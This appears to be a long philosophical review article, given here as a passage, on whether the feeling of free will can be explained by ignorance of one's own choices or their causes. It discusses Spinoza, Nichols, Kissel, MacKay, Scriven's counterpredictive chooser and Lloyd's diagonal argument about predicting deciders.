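# Whether the feeling of free will can be explained by not knowing one's own future choices

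## What the feeling of free will is, and what would count as explaining it

The feeling of free will is the experience, while choosing, that more than one option is open and that the choice is up to oneself. It accompanies small decisions as well as large ones. A diner hesitating between pizza and pasta, for example, feels that she could order either and that only her own decision will settle which. Philosophers have long appealed to this feeling in arguments about whether people really have free will, and psychologists have begun to study it.

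One explanation of why it seems so is that she cannot tell which dish she will order until she has made up her mind. As far as she can tell, she may still order either one, and this would be true even if her upbringing and her last meal had fixed the order hours ago. *Ignorance accounts* explain the feeling of free will, wholly or partly, by *outcome ignorance*, which is not knowing which option one will choose. Fernandes (2016), in *Varieties of Epistemic Freedom*, reduces these accounts to two claims: to seem free to herself, a person must be ignorant of what she will decide, and this ignorance is part of the reason she seems free.

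The main objection is that not knowing what one will do or think next is neither sufficient nor necessary for feeling free. People seldom know which tune will come into their heads next, but they do not feel free about it. A diner who has ordered the same pasta every Friday for ten years may know what she is about to order and feel no less free in ordering it.

### Determinism and the positions on free will

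*Do we have (in)compatibilist phenomenology of deliberation?* (Honma and Inarimori, 2025) defines determinism as the thesis that the entire state of the world at some past time, together with the laws of nature, fixes every later state. This includes people's choices. Deliberation still affects what people do in a deterministic world, since the diner's weighing of pizza against pasta is among the causes of her order. But determinism rules out her ordering differently given exactly the same past and laws.

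Compatibilists hold that free will can exist if determinism is true, and incompatibilists hold that it cannot. Libertarians (the term is unrelated to politics here) are incompatibilists who think that people do have free will and that determinism is therefore false. Incompatibilists differ over what determinism would take away. According to *Free Will* in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, many require the ability to act otherwise with all the physical facts held fixed, while some require that the agent be the source of the action in a way that rules out a complete set of causes existing before the decision. *Incompatibilist (Nondeterministic) Theories of Free Will* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a familiar picture of free will that includes both open alternatives and an agent who is the ultimate origin of what she does. Even if determinism is false, it isn't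 clear that people have free will, since a person hardly controls a random event in her brain.

One can ask why the diner feels free without taking a side here. The dispute matters once one asks whether her feeling is accurate.

### Four parts of the feeling

In *The Experience of Free Agency*, Deery and Nahmias (2023) describe a parent who is about to play soccer with the children on a day off when a colleague calls from work. The parent can answer or decline. Two features of the experience stand out: both options seem available, and the choice between them seems to be the parent's own. Two other experiences usually accompany these, and writers on free will do not always distinguish the four.

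The *sense of agency* is the experience of being the one who performs an action and brings about its effects. The diner has it when she raises a hand to call the waiter, and would lack it if her arm jerked up in a spasm. *The Phenomenology of Agency* (Bayne, 2008) compares two neurological disorders in which patients cannot inhibit actions that nearby objects trigger. Patients with utilization behaviour will put on several pairs of sunglasses at once and show no inclination to disown the act. Patients with an anarchic hand, which may take food from a neighbour's plate against their wishes, typically say that the hand has a will of its own. One patient had the first disorder in his right hand and the second in his left, and only the left hand troubled him. Bayne tentatively suggests that the sense of agency is missing for the anarchic hand and more or less normal in utilization behaviour.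 If that is right, a patient can have the sense of agency without any sign of having experienced alternatives.

The *experience of open options* is the part people would express as "I could do either". The meaning of "could" is controversial, and Honma and Inarimori separate three readings. On the first, the diner could order either dish with everything about her and the world exactly as it is. On the second, she would succeed in ordering whichever dish she wanted or tried to order. On the third, nothing she knows or believes rules out her ordering either one. Only the first reading conflicts with determinism, and the third is the one that suits an ignorance account. Surveys of how people describe the feeling have given conflicting results.

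This experience can occur without any impression of producing the choice. In *The Phenomenology of Free Will*, Nahmias, Morris and colleagues (2004) quote the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who thinks that we wait to see how we are going to decide, and that the decision then "bubbles up to consciousness from we know not where". Suppose the diner's decision comes to her in that way. Both dishes seemed open to her until then, but she did not experience herself as making the choice.

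The *sense of undeterminedness* is the impression that nothing already settles which option one will take. A very similar impression can occur without choice. Someone watching a coin spin may have the impression that nothing yet settles how it will land, with no sense that the result is up to her. When people choose, it is hard to say whether they have this impression at all. Deery and Nahmias set out an argument by the philosopher Terry Horgan, who distinguishes not experiencing one's behaviour as determined from experiencing it as not determined. The diner certainly does not experience her choice as determined, since she feels nothing pushing her inexorably to the pasta. It takes a further step, perhaps a mistaken one, to conclude that she experiences it as not determined. Bayne doubts that experience could represent so much, because it would have to exclude physical causes of every kind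 as well as psychological ones. Holton, in *The Act of Choice*, proposes the more modest view that choosers can be aware that their beliefs and desires do not by themselves settle what they choose. This is often true, and it leaves open the possibility that something else does.

The *sense of being the source of the choice* is the experience that the choice comes from oneself. It resembles the sense of agency, but concerns choosing rather than acting. A smoker who has resolved to quit may light a cigarette, experience the movement of her hand as entirely her own, and still feel that the craving made the choice. The sense of being the source can also occur when the options do not seem open. Dennett uses Martin Luther's "Here I stand; I can do no other" as an example of a free action, and whatever Luther felt, he was not disclaiming the decision. Philosophers disagree about how much this experience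 contains. Some libertarians think it includes a self that causes the choice over and above its beliefs and desires, while on a thinner description the self is only the place where those beliefs and desires produce the choice.

The feeling of free will, as defined at the start, consists of the experience of open options and the sense of being the source of one's choice. A sense of agency accompanies it whenever one acts on the choice. The sense that the choice is undetermined may be part of the feeling, or it may be an interpretation people add when a philosopher asks. These distinctions matter for ignorance accounts. It is easy to see how not knowing which dish she will order could make both dishes seem open to the diner, and fairly easy to see how it could make her order seem unsettled, but much harder to see how it could make her feel that she is the source of the order.

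### Feeling free, believing it and being free

A convinced determinist reading a menu believes that the past has already settled what he will order, but the options feel as open to him as to anyone else. Bayne compares this to the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two lines of equal length still look unequal to someone who has measured them. People can also believe in free will without feeling it at a given moment. For example, a lifelong believer may cross a busy road, deep in conversation, without any experience of choosing how to cross it.

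The distinction is hard to apply in practice, because researchers rely on what people say, and people may report their beliefs when asked about their experience. Philosophers are probably more prone to this than others. Nahmias and colleagues suspect that philosophers introspect "through the lens of their theoretical commitments", so that libertarians find libertarian freedom in themselves and compatibilists find something more modest.

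Being free is different from feeling free. Horgan, in *Causal Compatibilism about Agentive Phenomenology*, asks whether human beings are really agents of the kind they experience themselves to be, and the answer could be no even if everyone always felt free. The diner may feel that both dishes are open to her when the kitchen has run out of pasta. Schwarz, in *The Mystery of Agency*, mentions a well-known philosophical case in which a demon monitors someone's deliberation and stands ready to prevent one of the choices. If she doesn't know about the demon, her experience is the same as it would be without him.

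### Three kinds of ignorance

The claim that we feel free because we are ignorant can mean at least three things, and an argument for one may not support the others.

Outcome ignorance is not knowing which option one will choose. Fernandes gives the example of Tamsin, who is deliberating about whether to go to bed or stay up reading. On the modest version of outcome ignorance that Fernandes favours, Tamsin's beliefs must leave each option a serious possibility, but she can still think she is much more likely to go to bed.

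*Cause ignorance* is not knowing what makes one choose as one does. The diner might be sure that she will have the pasta without knowing that the smell of garlic from the next table is the reason. She might also know every consideration that influences her and still not know what she will choose. So either kind of ignorance can occur without the other, although in most choices people have some of both.

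Lastly, a chooser may not know what her options would lead to, which is different from not knowing which one she will choose. Schwarz discusses a case from the philosopher Frank Jackson about Jill, a physician who has three drugs for a minor skin condition. Drug A would relieve the symptoms without curing the patient. Of drugs B and C, one would cure him and the other would kill him, and Jill cannot find out which is which. The sensible choice is A, and Jill may have no doubt that she will give it, even though she doesn't know what B and C would do. Conversely, a diner may know every dish by heart and still be unable to decide what to order. Honma and Inarimori object that one survey meant to bear on the ignorance account confused these two kinds of ignorance. Its question was about not knowing which of two buttons paid a bonus, but the account concerns not knowing which button one will press.

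Holton uses a related kind of ignorance, not knowing which option is best, for a different purpose. On his account, it explains why people have to make choices. People often face several good options and lack the time or information to rank them, so they need a capacity to choose without first judging one option best. To the charge that this identifies freedom with ignorance, Holton replies that "Choice is a real process, made necessary by our ignorance". He does not treat the experience of choosing as an illusion, though he concedes that if we knew what we were going to do, we would perhaps not experience choice as we do now.

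### Tests for an explanation

The first thing to check is whether outcome ignorance is present whenever the feeling of free will is. A single clear case of someone who knows what she will choose and feels free in choosing it would show that outcome ignorance is not necessary for the feeling. The Friday regular looks like such a case, but a defender of the modest version can answer that she only expects to order the pasta, and that the pizza remains a serious possibility until she orders.

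If not knowing the outcome produces the feeling of free will, then, other things being equal, people should feel freest when they are least sure what they will do. Nahmias and colleagues show how little agreement there is on this point. Libertarians tend to treat close calls, where the reasons are nearly balanced, as the model of a free choice, while compatibilists tend to treat confident decisions that way. Another difficulty is that people who are deliberating usually do not know what they will choose and usually feel free, so ignorance and the feeling could go together merely because deliberation brings both. Separating the effects of ignorance from those of deliberation requires cases of ignorance without deliberation, or of deliberation by someone who already knows what they will choose.

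Finally, the explanation has to account for this feeling in particular. Kissel (2022), in *Thinking Reasonably about Indeterministic Choice Beliefs*, calls the corresponding requirement "No Overgeneralization" and uses it against the view that people believe their choices are undetermined because they don't experience anything as determining them. Someone who sees a ball land in a potted plant just before the lights go out doesn't experience anything as making the lights go out, but she would never conclude that nothing did. A similar objection applies to explaining the feeling of free will by outcome ignorance, since people don't feel that their dreams are up to them, even though they don't know what they will dream tonight.

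The dream refutes the ignorance account if the account claims that not knowing the outcome is sufficient for the feeling. If ignorance is only one ingredient, the dream is consistent with the account, and only cases where someone knows the outcome and still has the feeling can count against it. A defender of this weaker claim must name the other ingredients and show that they do not fully explain the feeling on their own.

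Kissel adds two conditions, mainly for accounts on which people *infer* that they are free. The inference should not be obviously unreasonable, given how widespread the belief is, and the account should fit the best available science. Fernandes in effect adds another condition, that an explanation should appeal to something less mysterious than the appearance of freedom and should not assume that appearance. She criticizes the *unconstraint account*, on which we seem free because, while deciding, we may form beliefs about our own act that our evidence does not dictate. Fernandes argues that this account works only if it already seems to us that we can form either belief at will, so it assumes the apparent freedom it is meant to explain.

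### Why an explanation could debunk the feeling or vindicate it

A *debunking explanation* explains why people believe something without giving any reason to think the belief true. David Velleman's *Epistemic Freedom* (1989), the source of one unconstraint account, contains an example. The diner can say "I'll have the pizza" or "I'll have the pasta", and whichever she says will be right. Velleman holds that people mistake this license to say either thing for a kind of freedom that is incompatible with determinism and that they may not have.

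Schwarz reaches a similar result by imagining how to design a robot. Its database would record the likely effects of its motor commands but not their causes, so that the robot won't reason backward and choose a command merely because it prefers the past that would go with it. Such a robot would represent its own options as interventions from outside the causal order, whether or not its world was deterministic. If people are built in roughly this way, their sense that their choices are undetermined is not evidence for or against determinism. In general, a debunking explanation of a belief leaves open whether the belief is true.

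Whether the explanation also means that the feeling is mistaken depends on what the feeling represents. If the experience of open options amounts to "nothing I know rules out either dish", then outcome ignorance makes it accurate. A compatibilist can therefore welcome an ignorance account, and Fernandes cites the philosopher Tomis Kapitan as using one to explain what freedom in deliberation is. If the experience amounts to "I could order either with the past and the laws just as they are", and determinism is true, then the feeling is wrong even when the mind is working normally, and people are under an illusion for most of their waking lives. Bayne calls this kind of error deep, in contrast to the superficial error of a mechanism that misfires.

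Oisín Deery has proposed a way to avoid that conclusion even on the demanding reading, and Deery and Nahmias explain it by an analogy with colour. We seem to see redness as a simple quality spread over the surface of an apple, but probably no apple has such a quality. We still distinguish seeing a red apple from hallucinating one, because apples do have whatever property normally causes experiences of red. Similarly, an experience of libertarian freedom might be accurate by an ordinary standard if the chooser has whatever capacities normally underlie such experiences. A critic may well object that this makes the feeling accurate only by lowering the standard for accuracy.

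One part of the feeling may also be accurate while another is unsupported. If the diner's experience of open options concerns only what she knows, then not knowing what she will choose could make that experience accurate. The same ignorance could still leave her sense that the choice is undetermined without support.

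## Not knowing the causes of one's choices

The oldest explanation that traces the feeling of free will to ignorance concerns ignorance of what causes our choices, not of what we will choose. The Dutch philosopher Baruch Spinoza thought that everything, including human choice, happens of necessity, so he needed to explain why most people believe otherwise. In Part II of *The Ethics*, published in 1677, he argued that people think themselves free because they are conscious of their actions but ignorant of the causes that determine them. He added that when people say their actions depend on the will, the words have no idea behind them, because nobody knows what the will is or how it moves the body.

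His best-known illustration comes from a letter of 1674. The mathematician Ehrenfried Walther von Tschirnhaus had objected that anyone who consults his own consciousness finds that he can wish to write or not wish to. Spinoza asked his reader to imagine a stone that keeps moving after something has pushed it. If the stone could think, and knew that it was trying as hard as it could to keep moving, it would be "conscious merely of its own endeavour" and would believe that it was completely free and kept moving only because it wanted to. Spinoza thought people are in the same position, because they know what they desire but not what made them desire it. A baby thinks that it wants milk freely, and a drunk man thinks that he freely says things he will regret when he is sober. Spinoza suggested that experience doesn't correct the mistake because people can easily overrule slight desires by remembering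 something else, which encourages them to think that they have the same power over all their other desires.

Spinoza's stone has only part of the feeling of free will. He describes it as "not at all indifferent", so it isn't hesitating between going on and stopping, and nothing suggests that it feels it could do either. It wrongly believes that it moves only because it wants to. Not knowing about the push isn't enough to explain this belief, because the stone could leave the cause of its movement an open question, as people do with most things whose causes they don't know. It must also assume that it would know about any other cause.

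### Nichols's inference from introspection

The philosopher Shaun Nichols makes this assumption explicit in his paper *The Indeterminist Intuition* (2012) and his book *Bound* (2015). He starts from introspection, which is attending to what goes on in one's own mind. In his view people arrive at the belief that their choices are undetermined by reasoning roughly as follows:

1. Introspection shows me no sufficient cause of my choice, that is, no cause or set of causes that guaranteed it.
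2. If my choice had a sufficient cause, introspection would show it to me.
3. So my choice has no sufficient cause.

Few people would put it this way, and they may never think of the assumption about what introspection would show. But reasoning of this form can be good. Someone who sees no elephant in her kitchen can conclude that there isn't one, because she would see it if there were. She can't rule out bacteria this way, because she wouldn't see them. The diner notices that she is hungry, that she likes pasta and that she had pizza yesterday, and none of this seems to guarantee that she will order the pasta. If she thinks she would notice anything else relevant, as she would notice an elephant, she will conclude that nothing guarantees it.

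Nichols thinks that people also have an opposite tendency. A review of *Bound* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes it as an "explanatory compulsion", an expectation that every event has a cause, which inclines people toward deterministic explanations of human action. On this view, the philosophical problem of free will arises because people look for the causes they expect their own choices to have and don't find enough of them.

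The explanation debunks the belief that choices are undetermined because introspection is a poor guide to the causes of decisions. If one diner's order had a sufficient cause somewhere in her brain and another's had none, both would find the same few reasons by introspection and conclude that their choices were undetermined. Since they would believe this either way, their belief is no evidence that it is true. Nichols writes that "our intuition of indeterminism counts for nothing". He offers two models of how the intuition arises and finds the same fault in both.

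As the reviewer points out, Nichols has no direct objection to libertarianism, and his argument mainly challenges libertarians whose case rests on the intuition. They now have to explain why anyone should try to vindicate it.

### Whether people reason this way

The claim that introspection shows no sufficient cause of a decision is fairly secure. Kozuch and Nichols (2011), in *Awareness of Unawareness*, compare decisions with collisions between billiard balls, where one ball plausibly appears to make the other move. Some mental events are similar. For example, seeing Bob may immediately produce the belief that he is here, whether one likes it or not. Decisions rarely feel like that, and Kozuch and Nichols cite Horgan's observation that people experience their reasons as inclining them to act without necessitating it.

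People may not need to infer from their ignorance of the causes that their choices are undetermined. If they already experience their choices as undetermined, they can take that experience at face value. Deery, Bedke and Nichols (2013) found that people describe their experience as conflicting with determinism. In *Why people believe in indeterminist free will*, Deery argues that the belief comes from the experience of choosing itself, and uses prospection, the mental simulation of possible futures to guide action, to explain how. On this view, people could have the belief without assuming anything about how much introspection would show.

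Introspection does miss causes of our behavior. In a 1966 experiment that Kozuch and Nichols describe, the psychologist Richard Nisbett and a colleague gave people a dummy pill and then a series of increasingly strong electric shocks. They told some people that the pill would cause palpitations, irregular breathing and butterflies in the stomach, which are effects of the shocks. They told others to expect itching, numb feet and a slight headache. The people who expected palpitations accepted on average four times as much shock, apparently because they blamed the pill for what they felt. But only three of the twelve reported making this connection. When the researchers asked one participant why he had taken so much, he gave a typical answer, that he had built radios as a boy and had perhaps got used to shocks.

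Nichols's argument also depends on people being unaware of this limitation, and Kozuch and Nichols ran five surveys to test this. In one, 99 undergraduates rated their agreement with the statement that they could usually see what led them to a decision if they paid attention to their thoughts. The average was 5.47 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.69 for the same statement about urges. In another, students read about the shock experiment without its ending, and tended to expect that the people in it would have known they were blaming the pill (5.23 out of 7). Other students read about an experiment in which memorizing the words "ocean" and "moon" made people more likely to name Tide when asked for a detergent, and tended to expect that people would not have noticed the influence (3.19). Kozuch and Nichols excluded the half of the students who misunderstood the experiment they had read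 about.

The causes of decisions may seem easier to know by introspection because people think of decisions as reasoned. Kozuch and Nichols told one group of respondents that players in a money game gave more to a stranger when there was a webcam on the monitor, and told another group that players gave more when there was a drawing of an eye. Being on camera is an intelligible reason for generosity, and respondents tended to think that players would know the webcam had influenced them. They tended to think that players would not know about the influence of the drawing, which provides no such reason.

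These results support a weaker assumption than the one Nichols needs. People who think they can usually see what led them to a decision may mean only that they can name their main reasons, not that those reasons were the only causes. Another of the surveys suggests that people do allow for hidden causes. Respondents tended to agree (5.2 out of 7) that a man who is deciding to go outside, and paying close attention to his thoughts and feelings, could really not know why he is deciding to.

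Nichols could say instead that people expect to find a sufficient cause most of the time. Failing to find one would then be some evidence that there is none, but hardly enough for a firm conviction, and Kissel describes the belief as entrenched and hard to dislodge by reflection. The argument also has to explain beliefs about other people's choices. The diner thinks that the man at the next table could have ordered something else too, though she has no introspective access to him. Perhaps she reasons that he is like her, but the argument would have to add that step.

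### The overgeneralization objection

Kissel (2018), in *Indeterministic intuitions and the Spinozan strategy* (*Mind & Language*), calls explanations like Spinoza's and Nichols's the "Spinozan strategy". Kissel regards the two models in *Bound* as the most complete and empirically plausible versions, and argues that both fail. Explanations of this kind tend to overgeneralize, as the earlier example of the ball and the lights showed. A twitching eyelid is a closer comparison, because it is part of the person's own behaviour. People have no idea what makes their eyelids twitch, but they don't conclude that the twitching has no cause.

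One could reply that people know lights and eyelids have causes, and so assume a hidden cause. Kissel answers that this still leaves unexplained why people don't assume the same about their choices, unless they already think choices are different.

Nichols has a better reply, which is that people think they can see what goes into their decisions. They don't think they can see all the causes of a twitch, so they conclude nothing from not seeing one. To explain why people would be overconfident about decisions in particular, Kozuch and Nichols appeal to the *illusion of explanatory depth*, a finding by the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil. Rozenblit and Keil asked people to rate how well they understood devices such as zippers and flush toilets, then to write a detailed causal explanation and rate themselves again. The second ratings were markedly lower for devices, but not for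 film plots or procedures such as baking cookies.

Rozenblit and Keil suggest that people overestimate how well they understand devices because the parts are visible and because it is hard to tell when an explanation is complete. Kozuch and Nichols think the same is true of decisions, because people notice distinct thoughts and intentions, can easily tell a story that connects them, and rarely encounter anything that proves the story wrong.

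Kissel objects that overconfidence about decisions is too much like overconfidence about devices to explain why only decisions seem undetermined, and that no current evidence supports a stronger illusion for choices. This seems right. A person who thinks she understands her zipper, and then can't say why it sticks, assumes she has missed something about the zipper, not that it sticks for no sufficient reason. If she were merely overconfident about her decisions, she would probably react the same way when she couldn't find what settled them. Students in the survey also gave themselves only somewhat more insight into decisions than into urges, so on this account urges should seem almost as undetermined as decisions, and I doubt that they do.

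Kissel also objects that the illusion occurs with things people take to be deterministic, such as locks and bicycles. Nichols would then be assuming that people think of choices as deterministic mechanisms in order to explain why they think choices are undetermined. This objection is weaker, because Kozuch and Nichols trace the illusion to salient parts and a lack of feedback, and a process could have both without anyone having a view about whether it is deterministic.

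### Mistaking reasons for causes

In the 2022 paper, Kissel proposes a different kind of debunking explanation, based on how people do experience choosing. When people deliberate, they mostly think of their desires and beliefs as reasons for an option, and seldom as causes pushing them toward it. These reasons usually leave more than one option open. Kissel adapts an example from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, in which someone has resolved to eat wholesome food and has three suitable dishes in front of her, one high in protein, one in vitamins and one in energy. She has a reason to take each dish, but her reasons don't compel her to take any particular one. Kissel calls explanations that build on this experience *reasons-based accounts*.

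The simplest such account is that people don't think of choices as the sort of thing that could have causes. On this view, reasons justify a choice, and asking whether they caused it would be like asking whether one plus one causes two. Kissel raises two problems. First, reasons also justify beliefs, but people don't think their beliefs are undetermined. If anything, they think they can't help believing what they have most reason to believe. Second, there is evidence that people sometimes regard reasons as causes of their choices.

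Another account uses that evidence. The person with the three dishes notices that her reasons did not compel her choice. She also thinks of her reasons as the causes of her choice, so she concludes that its causes did not compel her. While deliberating, she may consider no causes except her reasons, which makes this conclusion easier to reach. Kissel thinks this fits common views about addiction. When we explain why an alcoholic took a beer from the fridge, we think of her alcoholism rather than her deliberation, and we are less inclined to regard the choice as undetermined.

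But the reasoning shifts halfway through from what reasons require to what causes guarantee. A choice that no reason requires may still have a cause that guarantees it. Kissel also points out that if people identified reasons with causes, they should make the reverse inference too, that reason requires any choice with a sufficient cause. They don't seem to do this. So Kissel suggests a weaker idea, that people treat the pull of their reasons as *evidence* about the pull of causes, and leaves it for later work. Stubborn and weak-willed people regularly act against their better judgment, which shows that reasons can pull hard without guaranteeing the action. People might conclude that causes don't guarantee it either.

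Ignorance of causes plays a smaller part in reasons-based accounts than in Nichols's. Nichols thinks people infer that their choices are undetermined partly from their failure to find a sufficient cause. For Kissel, this failure only allows the mistaken belief to arise, since someone who experienced her choice as causally necessitated would presumably not form it. If Nichols is right, learning how much introspection misses should make people less sure that their choices are undetermined, whereas on Kissel's account their confidence should depend more on whether their reasons are nearly balanced or strongly favour one option.

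Neither approach explains the whole feeling of free will. Kissel concedes that they do not explain why our choices seem to be up to us or why we seem able to have done otherwise.

### Ignorance of causes compared with ignorance of outcomes

A person in the shock experiment who has just decided to accept the next shock knows what he is going to do. He does not know that a remark about a pill is part of the reason, and he may well believe that nothing made him decide as he did. Cause ignorance could help to explain this belief, but outcome ignorance could not, at least not directly, because he has already made up his mind.

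A woman choosing between two phone contracts has resolved to take whichever costs less over two years. She can see all the charges but hasn't added them up. She therefore knows everything that will determine her choice, but not which contract she will choose. She may not know why she cares so much about price, but that doesn't affect which contract is cheaper. She can't make Nichols's inference, because she knows what will determine her choice. If both contracts seem open to her, that is because she hasn't added up the charges.

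The two kinds of ignorance are therefore suited to explaining different parts of the feeling. Not knowing the causes of her choice could lead someone to think that nothing settles it or, like Spinoza's stone, that it comes from her alone. Not knowing the outcome could make several options seem open while she is still deciding. Once the diner has ordered the pasta, she knows what she chose, but she may never learn what caused the choice, and she may go on thinking that she could have had the pizza. Ignorance of the causes explains that lasting belief more easily. To explain it by ignorance of the outcome, one has to add that the diner remembers how open the choice seemed before she made it.

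## Why a chooser often cannot work out its choice in advance

The woman with the two phone contracts could find out which one she will choose by adding up the charges. But she has resolved to take the cheaper contract, so finishing the sum also settles her choice, and she can't know the choice before she makes it. Several physicists and philosophers have argued that choosers in general face a similar obstacle, even in a deterministic world and even if they know everything about their own brains. If they are right, outcome ignorance has a cause beyond a lack of information or time to think.

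### When a prediction changes the chooser

In 1950 the philosopher Karl Popper argued that prediction has limits even in classical physics, which people usually regard as deterministic. He claimed that no predictor, by which he meant a calculating machine made of ordinary matter, can fully predict its own future states. According to Fink's *Indeterminacy of a Free Choice*, Popper thought that this also limits what a predictor can work out about other predictors. A predictor disturbs whatever it interacts with, and it cannot calculate the disturbance without predicting its own behaviour. An astronomer can ignore her effect on Jupiter, but a predictor can't ignore its effect on another predictor, because predictors have to amplify weak signals from whatever they measure.

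Rummens and Cuypers (2009), in *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability*, find three arguments in Popper's paper and think that none quite succeeds. Two concern whether a machine could hold a complete description of itself, including its own activity of describing. Both depend on the machine's limited capacity, so they leave open what a more powerful predictor could do. The third uses Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which implies that a consistent and sufficiently powerful mathematical system cannot prove its own consistency. Popper imagined asking a computer whether it will later be able to settle the consistency of the information it will then contain. Rummens and Cuypers reply that an engineer could build a computer that answers every mathematical question with an error message, which would be easy to predict.

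The brain researcher Donald MacKay gave a simpler argument in *On the Logical Indeterminacy of a Free Choice* (1960) and *Man as a Mechanism* (1960). In *Man as a Mechanism*, he imagined a scientist who can observe everything in your brain and writes a description of it for you to read. If the description concerns the part that deals with metabolism, you can believe it without changing what it describes. If it concerns your breathing, the excitement of reading it may change how fast you breathe, though the scientist can allow for this by writing down the rate you will have after reading. But if it concerns the part of your brain that is about to take in the description, whatever he writes will change that part as you read. He cannot allow for this change, because your brain would already have to be in the state that reading will produce.

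So the description may be accurate as long as the scientist keeps it to himself, but you would be wrong to believe it, because believing it would make it out of date. MacKay called such a description "logically indeterminate" for the person it describes. He thought you can correctly believe that you have a decision to make and that nothing will settle it unless you do.

A member of the audience, Major C. W. Hume, suggested a way round this. The scientist might work out that a certain man, if told he will choose porridge, will choose prunes out of "cussedness". The scientist could then announce porridge and privately predict prunes. MacKay replied that the scientist then isn't offering the man a prediction the man ought to believe. If the scientist revealed his real prediction, it would lose its validity.

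Fink objects that the scientist might look for a prediction that takes its own effect into account and so remains true when the man hears it. MacKay allows this for breathing, and the same may be possible for many choices. Suppose that someone forecasts the diner's order and tells her. With two dishes on the menu, her order can depend on the forecast in only four ways. She may order pizza whatever she hears, order pasta whatever she hears, order the dish the forecast names, or order the other dish. In every case except the last, at least one forecast will come true after she hears it. MacKay's argument is much stronger for a detailed description of the diner's brain than for a forecast of her order, because hearing a forecast can change a great deal in her brain without changing what she orders.

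MacKay also held that an accurate prediction isn't really true if the chooser would be wrong to believe it. Rummens and Cuypers find this notion of truth implausible. If the scientist privately predicts that the man will eat prunes and he does, the prediction was true, even though announcing it would have led him to eat something else. On this more ordinary view of truth, the man lacks knowledge that the scientist has.

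### The chooser who defies every prediction

The diner who always orders the other dish is a version of a case that the philosopher Michael Scriven made prominent in 1965. If the forecaster announces pizza, she orders pasta, and if he announces pasta, she orders pizza. Rummens and Cuypers express the case in two equations. Let P be the prediction and A the action. The prediction is correct if P = A, but once the diner has heard it, she makes sure that A = not-P. Both equations cannot hold, because P would then equal not-P. A compliant diner always orders what she hears, so A = P and any announcement will be correct. Both diners may be fully deterministic, and they differ only in how they react to the announcement.

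The defiant chooser can be a simple machine. Ismael (2019), in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, describes a box, which a few lines of code could run, that flashes a red light when someone enters the prediction "green" and a green light when someone enters "red". A forecaster who has to enter his prediction before the box flashes will be wrong, even if he knows exactly how the box works and has unlimited time and computing power. If someone else enters a prediction instead, he can easily say which light will flash. People can behave like the box too. Ismael (2016), in *The Paradox of Predictability*, expects most of us to agree that we could adopt a policy of acting against any prediction we heard and that nothing would stop us from carrying it out.

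The forecaster can fail without lacking any knowledge. Suppose his rule is to announce pizza whenever he can't find a forecast that would come true once announced. Anyone who knows the rule and the diner, including the forecaster, can work out that he will announce pizza and she will order pasta. But he can't announce that she will order pasta, because she would then order pizza. Some early critics thought the outcome depended on who could calculate faster. Rummens and Cuypers answer by requiring the forecaster to make his announcement at a fixed time before the choice, so that the diner always has time to react.

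In Scriven's own version, the chooser has the same information and ability to calculate as the forecaster, so she can work out the prediction herself, without being told it, and do the opposite. This version bears most directly on self-prediction, which is forecasting one's own choice from evidence, as an observer would. If the diner calculated from the state of her brain that she was going to order pasta, she would learn this while she could still order pizza. As Ismael puts it, the output of the simulation would become available as input to the decision. She could then defy the forecast, or she could just as well order the pasta. Rummens and Cuypers think that when a choice depends on a revealed prediction, the choice and the prediction will generally not match. But if she really likes pasta, the forecast may make no difference to what she orders.

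None of this rules out determinism. Rummens and Cuypers distinguish an observer outside the universe, whose predictions affect nothing, from a forecaster inside it, whose predictions are physical events with effects. The outside observer could predict both what the forecaster will announce and how the diner will respond. Ismael gives a further reason why nobody inside the universe could predict everything. In Newton's physics, a list of past events settles what happens next only if it is complete, because something missing from it might interfere. However much an observer adds to her list, she can't tell from the list itself that it is complete. In relativity, nothing travels faster than light, so what happens to the diner next year may depend on events so distant that no signal from them could have reached her yet.

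Izolda Takács goes further and concludes from the same paradox that scientific determinism contradicts itself. This doesn't follow if determinism means only that the past and the laws fix what happens. A deterministic program can run Ismael's box, and a contradiction arises only if one adds that somebody must be able to tell the box correctly what it will do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* points out that determinism alarms people because it means the distant past settles their every move, whether or not anyone can predict it.

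### Lloyd's proof

The physicist Seth Lloyd offers a different argument, which does not depend on anyone hearing a prediction or being contrary by temperament. In *A Turing test for free will* (2013), he argues that choosers cannot in general predict their own decisions, and proposes that this is why most people regard themselves as free.

Lloyd calls anything that makes decisions a *decider*. He assumes that deciders are physical systems and that a computer could in principle simulate the laws of physics. A *Turing machine*, an idealized computer with a finite list of rules and unlimited memory, can therefore represent how a decider makes decisions. To keep things simple, Lloyd considers only problems with a yes-or-no answer. Given such a problem, a decider answers yes, answers no, or never answers.

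Because each decider has a finite list of rules, one can put all possible deciders in a numbered list, and one can number the problems too. Then one can imagine an endless table with a row for each decider and a column for each problem. Its top corner might look like this:

| | Problem 1 | Problem 2 | Problem 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decider 1 | **yes** | no | yes |
| Decider 2 | no | **no** | never answers |
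| Decider 3 | yes | yes | **never answers** |

A general method for predicting decisions would be a program that could give the correct entry for any row and column, including "never answers". If somebody had written one, it would be easy to write another decider, called Contrary. When Contrary receives problem 1, it uses the program to look up what decider 1 does with problem 1, and does something different. It answers no if the entry is yes, and yes if the entry is no or "never answers". It does the same for problem 2 with decider 2, and so on along the diagonal of the table. In the corner above, its answers would be no, yes and yes.

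Contrary is a decider, so it must have its own row. Say it is decider 5,000. Given problem 5,000, it looks up decider 5,000's answer to that problem, which is its own answer, and gives a different one. But its answer can't differ from itself, so Contrary cannot exist. Anyone who had the program could build Contrary, so the program cannot exist either. Alan Turing used essentially the same argument to prove that no program can determine, for every program, whether that program will ever stop running.

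Contrary behaves like the defiant diner, except that it looks up the prediction instead of hearing it. In *Uncomputability and free will*, Mandayam Nayakar and Srikanth (2012) connect the two explicitly by constructing "an agent who reacts to a prediction about herself by falsifying it" and showing that a program for predicting agents would run forever when applied to her. They conclude that free will needs something beyond the physical, but this depends on their assumption that people have libertarian free will, which they think must be able to override physical processes. The diagonal argument alone does not support that assumption, since it applies equally to ordinary computer programs.

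Real choosers have limited time. A dog that must fight or flee, for example, will have to fight if it hasn't fled by a certain moment. Lloyd therefore gives each decider a deadline, measured in computing steps, and counts a failure to answer by then as a no. With a deadline, every decision is predictable in principle, because one can run a copy of the decider until then and see what it does. The remaining question is whether any general method can always give the answer in time.

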